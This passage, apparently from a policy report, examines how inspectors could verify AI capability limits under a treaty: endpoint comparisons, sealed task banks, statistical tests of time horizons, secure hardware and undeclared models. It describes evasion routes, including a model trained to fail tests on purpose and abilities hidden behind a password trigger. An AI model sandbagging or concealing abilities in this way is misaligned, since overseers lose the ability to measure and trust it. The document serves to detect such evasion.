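The two endpoints would legitimately differ on dangerous tasks because filters on the public one would block many of them. Inspectors should therefore compare the endpoints on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. They could start with the smaller text comparisons described earlier and run the larger accuracy test only if those showed a difference.

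If the declared endpoint scored higher than the public one, the developer might just be saving money by serving customers a model that is cheaper to run. If the public endpoint scored higher, the developer would have given inspectors a weaker model than it sells, and would need a very good explanation.

### A sealed question bank

Every task that inspectors send through an API may end up in the developer's logs, so the task bank needs two parts. Inspectors would use one part once, through APIs, and then retire it. They would keep the other part for tests on computers that the developer cannot read. If they tested every party's models within the same few weeks, they could use a single set of tasks for all of them.

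If each round uses new tasks, a later set may be easier or harder than the last. The monitoring body could measure the difference by first running every new task on several open-weight models on its own computers, where no developer would see the tasks. The weights of these reference models never change, so if they scored 10 points higher on the new set, that set would be easier. As in an arena, the body would have to add newer reference models as the old ones fell behind.

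Before each round, the body would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and scoring rules. If a government later accused it of changing the questions to get a particular result, the body could show the originals to experts both sides accept, who could check them against the fingerprint. It could publish harmless tasks after retiring them, so that anyone could check them for errors.

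Harack and colleagues recommend a similar division, with the testing infrastructure open to scrutiny and at least some of the test content secret. They suggest that major states also keep their own tests, which they never show to anyone. A state that distrusted the shared result could then compare it with the results of its own tests.

### Logs and settings

The treaty should forbid developers to keep the test requests. The EU's rules allow the Commission to require this. Inspectors could not confirm through an API that a developer had obeyed, but they could look for signs that it had not. A year after a test, they could give the developer's newest model some retired tasks that they had never published, mixed with new tasks measured to be equally difficult. Much better results on the old tasks than on the new ones would suggest that the developer had kept the old tasks and trained on them,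 while much worse results would suggest that it had taught the model to fail them.

A ban on logs conflicts with other parts of a verification scheme. Baker and colleagues describe methods in which a verifier checks that a data centre's operator described its work honestly by repeating part of the recorded work, which requires someone to store the prompts. They suggest that large users could keep their own records and produce them when asked. The monitoring body could do this for its own tests, so the developer would not need a copy.

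The parties would also have to agree on how far inspectors may go to get the model's best score. The rule should let them raise the token budget until the score stops improving, count the best result from several harnesses, and rerun any task on which the model cheated.

### A 24-hour limit

Suppose a treaty forbids deploying any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours, and inspectors estimate a model's horizon at 8.5 to 55 hours, METR's interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The limit lies inside the interval, so inspectors can't tell from this result whether the model complies.

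The middle of that interval, on the logarithmic scale that suits time horizons, is 21.6 hours. Although this is below the 24-hour limit, the model may not comply. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on that scale, the chance that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours is about 41%. An interval of the same relative width would lie wholly below the limit only if its middle were under 9.4 hours, and wholly above it only if its middle were over 61 hours, so any middle between those figures would leave compliance unresolved.

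Inspectors could do much better by concentrating on tasks near the limit. They don't need to know the exact horizon, only whether the model succeeds on more than half of the tasks that take people 24 hours. Suppose they give it 200 such tasks, one attempt each, and apply this rule:

- With 115 or more successes, they report that the model is above the limit.
- With 85 or fewer, they report that it is below.
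- With anything in between, they report that the test has not settled the question.

The table shows how often each verdict would occur if the model performs as well as it can and the human times are right. The rates come from the curve in the section on METR, with a slope of b = 0.6.

| True horizon | "Below" | "Unresolved" | "Above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 0% |
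| 12 hours | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 36 hours | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| 48 hours | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| 96 hours | 0% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |

The rule rarely gives a false verdict, but it often gives none for models within a factor of two of the limit. The parties could allow for this by choosing a lower limit. If their actual concern were models with 96-hour horizons, a 24-hour limit would catch such a model almost every time, provided it was tested honestly. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would give up about seven months of progress for that margin.

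The chance of a false "above" also grows with the number of models tested. If inspectors tested 20 models that were all exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false "above" would be about 33%. Requiring a second "above" on 200 new tasks would cut that to less than 1%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a 48-hour model from 81% to 65%. A second test would not help if the human times were wrong in the same way both times, so different people should time the second set.

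The main expense would be people. If three people each spent 24 hours on each of 200 tasks, timing them would take 14,400 hours of skilled work and cost about $1.4 million at an illustrative $100 an hour. The model's own attempts would cost $200,000, at one billion tokens per task and $1 per million tokens. To finish them in 30 days, the endpoint would have to process about 77,000 tokens a second, so a developer could obstruct the test by providing a slow connection. The EU's power to set a minimum speed would help prevent this.

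### When the results conflict

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence, starting by asking for clarification. According to arms control studies they cite, permanent commissions where experts from both sides meet regularly settle misunderstandings before they become disputes. The verifier could then investigate one organisation more closely, demand access that the treaty does not normally allow, and in extreme cases ask for computing clusters to be switched off during the investigation. Parties could also impose partial penalties to discourage a government from committing many small, ambiguous violations.

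Applied to capability tests, the first two stages might look like this:

| What inspectors find | First response | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The public endpoint beats the declared one | Ask for an explanation and repeat with new accounts | Inspect the weights and the software that runs them |
| The verdict is "unresolved" | Test again with new tasks near the limit | Use a larger budget and the reserved tasks on secure hardware |
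| The model fails easy tasks but solves hard ones | Reword the tasks and repeat them | Train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether the ability appears |
| The endpoint is slow, or the developer refuses access | Set a deadline | Treat the refusal as a breach |

The treaty should specify these steps in advance. If inspectors had to negotiate for the weights after an unwelcome test result, the developer could delay until the model was obsolete.

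### Tests and weights that both stay private

If testing moves beyond an API, the developer won't want inspectors to copy its weights, and inspectors won't want the developer to read their tasks. A trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier, could protect both the weights and the tasks.

The two sides would first agree on a testing program and inspect its code. The developer would then supply encrypted weights, and the inspectors would supply encrypted tasks. The chip would decrypt both only inside the sealed environment and only for the agreed program. It would then release the verdict with a signed fingerprint of the weights, which inspectors could compare with the one in the declaration. The verdict could not reveal anything close to a copy of the weights, because a choice of three verdicts carries less than two bits of information, while a large model's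 weights run to trillions of bits.

This secrecy makes cheating harder to detect, because inspectors who received only a verdict could not read records of the model's runs. They could run an AI reviewer inside the sealed environment, but both sides would have to trust it. The agreed program could instead release a small random sample of records after the developer's staff checked them for secrets, but this would give the developer some control over the evidence.

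A verifier could use the tests to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier that checks whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's military systems. They suggest that neutral countries could examine the tests, or that each side could build tools to check the other's tests, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

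The hardware is not yet ready for use between rival governments. When Scher and Thiergart reviewed it in late 2024, the sealed mode on Nvidia's H100 worked only with a single chip, and the largest models need more than one. Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks, and no chip had been tested enough in real-world use for either side to rely on it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would be one to four years before anyone could prove that the same model was used in training, testing and deployment.

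In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed unsolved technical problems, including how to trust chips from a supplier in a rival country. Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to a machine might defeat any protection built into it. They therefore favour a data centre that both sides have inspected and neither controls, which they think a few years of serious effort could achieve. Harack (2026) still presents such tools as new in *AI Verification*.

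Until then, inspectors could visit the developer and watch its staff run the tests on the declared weights. This requires no new technology, but the developer's staff would probably see the tasks, and the inspectors might see things the developer would rather hide. Scher and Thiergart accept that such physical access can often substitute for technical solutions that don't exist yet.

### Models that nobody declares

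Inspectors can't use an API to test a model that has no endpoint. A party could declare a modest model, let inspectors test it thoroughly, and keep a much stronger one for its own researchers or intelligence services.

Baker and colleagues would look for such models by checking whether declared work accounts for all the computing time in a party's data centres, leaving none for undeclared work. The accounts would have to be very accurate. If a country has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for 96% of their time over three months, the remaining 4% is equivalent to 4,000 chips running throughout, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues consider large-scale. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, because a model trained in the past could be running on a small cluster.

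Inspectors could also get evidence by interviewing engineers, and whistleblowers could report a model missing from the list. Intelligence agencies might infer a model's existence from its effects on the economy. But Scher and Thiergart point out that two of the most important uses of a secret model, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect this way. An agreement would probably restrict both uses.

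### Refusal and deliberate failure

A government might refuse a test if it thinks failing would be worse than the embarrassment of refusing. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make refusal itself a breach. Either rule also has to cover partial refusals, such as a daily cap on requests that makes the test take a year.

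Deliberate failure is more serious, because the developer appears to be cooperating. Under the 24-hour rule, a model with a true horizon of 96 hours would solve about 139 of the 200 tasks, so it would need to fail another 54 on purpose to get a verdict of "below". A "below" verdict from API testing should therefore be taken to mean only that the monitoring body did not find a breach.

Access to the weights would help inspectors find hidden abilities but might not be enough. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password. Inspectors could try to bring out the hidden ability by training the model further, but if it were hidden well enough, they might find no trace of it to strengthen. Checking the weights against the declared fingerprint would not help either, because the weights are the same with or without the password.

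Harack and colleagues suggest testing the training method instead. Inspectors would use the developer's algorithm to train several small models on data they trusted, measure how performance grew with size, and predict how well the full model should do. If they predicted 65% and the declared model scored 40%, the developer would have to explain the difference. This test would expose the developer's most valuable secrets and require a lot of computing, so it belongs near the end of an investigation.

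### Who writes the questions

Each government would suspect tasks written by the other. A country that wrote some of the tasks for its own model's test could tell its developers which ones the model should fail, while a rival that wrote them all could choose tasks that supported its accusation.

One solution is to collect tasks from all the parties and from neutral countries, and to test each model only on tasks that its own government did not write. A rival could still exaggerate how long its tasks take people, which would inflate the other side's time horizon, so neutral staff should time the tasks, with the reference models as a second check. Suppose a reference model solves 50% of the neutral countries' 24-hour tasks but 70% of one party's. On the same curve as before, that party's tasks would be about as hard as 6-hour tasks, and the monitoring body would have good reason to time them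 again.

Even if neutral people wrote the tests, countries could still disagree about which skills to test. That choice is partly political, since a country whose laboratories were strong in biology might prefer a limit based on programming. The parties would have to settle this in the treaty, because a technical body that decided it later would appear to favor some countries over others.

### Questions that teach

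A test of dangerous skills contains instructions for acquiring them. A bank of hacking tasks with worked solutions would be useful training data for a model built to attack computer networks, and sending the tasks through an API might give them to the developer under suspicion. A leaked test of biological weapons skills would be worse, because it could help people who have no model of their own.

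Inspectors can reduce the danger by testing related skills that are less harmful. CAISI drew its hacking test from a university's training platform, so the exercises were already available to students. Less direct tests are less conclusive, however, because a model may be good at student exercises and poor at real attacks, or the reverse. For biology, inspectors might ask about difficult but legitimate laboratory work, use the most sensitive questions only on secure hardware, and allow few people to read them.

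The monitoring body would also need to protect its results. A developer could learn what to improve from a report that its model failed at a particular step, and a record of a successful attack might contain a method that anyone could reuse. Publishing only the verdict would avoid both problems but give other countries less evidence for judging it. The consultative commission that Baker and colleagues describe could examine the rest of the results in private.

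### What arena data could add

Arena ratings are too easy to influence and too loosely related to dangerous skills for a monitoring body to use them to judge whether a party has broken an agreement. But they are free and appear within days of a model's release, so they could help the body decide what to investigate.

The list of competing models might be the most useful information. Researchers have already traced many of the unreleased models on Arena to the companies that made them. If inspectors traced one to a company in a treaty country and could not find it on that country's declared list, they could ask the country about that specific model. They could also watch for a model that does badly in official tests but easily beats the reference models when users give it real programming work.

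Unusual arena results can be a useful signal even if most of the models they flag are compliant. Suppose that 5% of models break a limit, and that unusual results flag 60% of those and 20% of the rest. About 14% of the flagged models would then be in breach, compared with 5% of all models. That would justify emailing the developer or testing the model sooner, but not accusing the developer of a breach.

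Arena data would do little to expose a government that kept its best model off the site. Any party that knew inspectors were watching could also tell its developers to stop testing there, so the monitoring body should expect the data to become less useful once it started relying on them.
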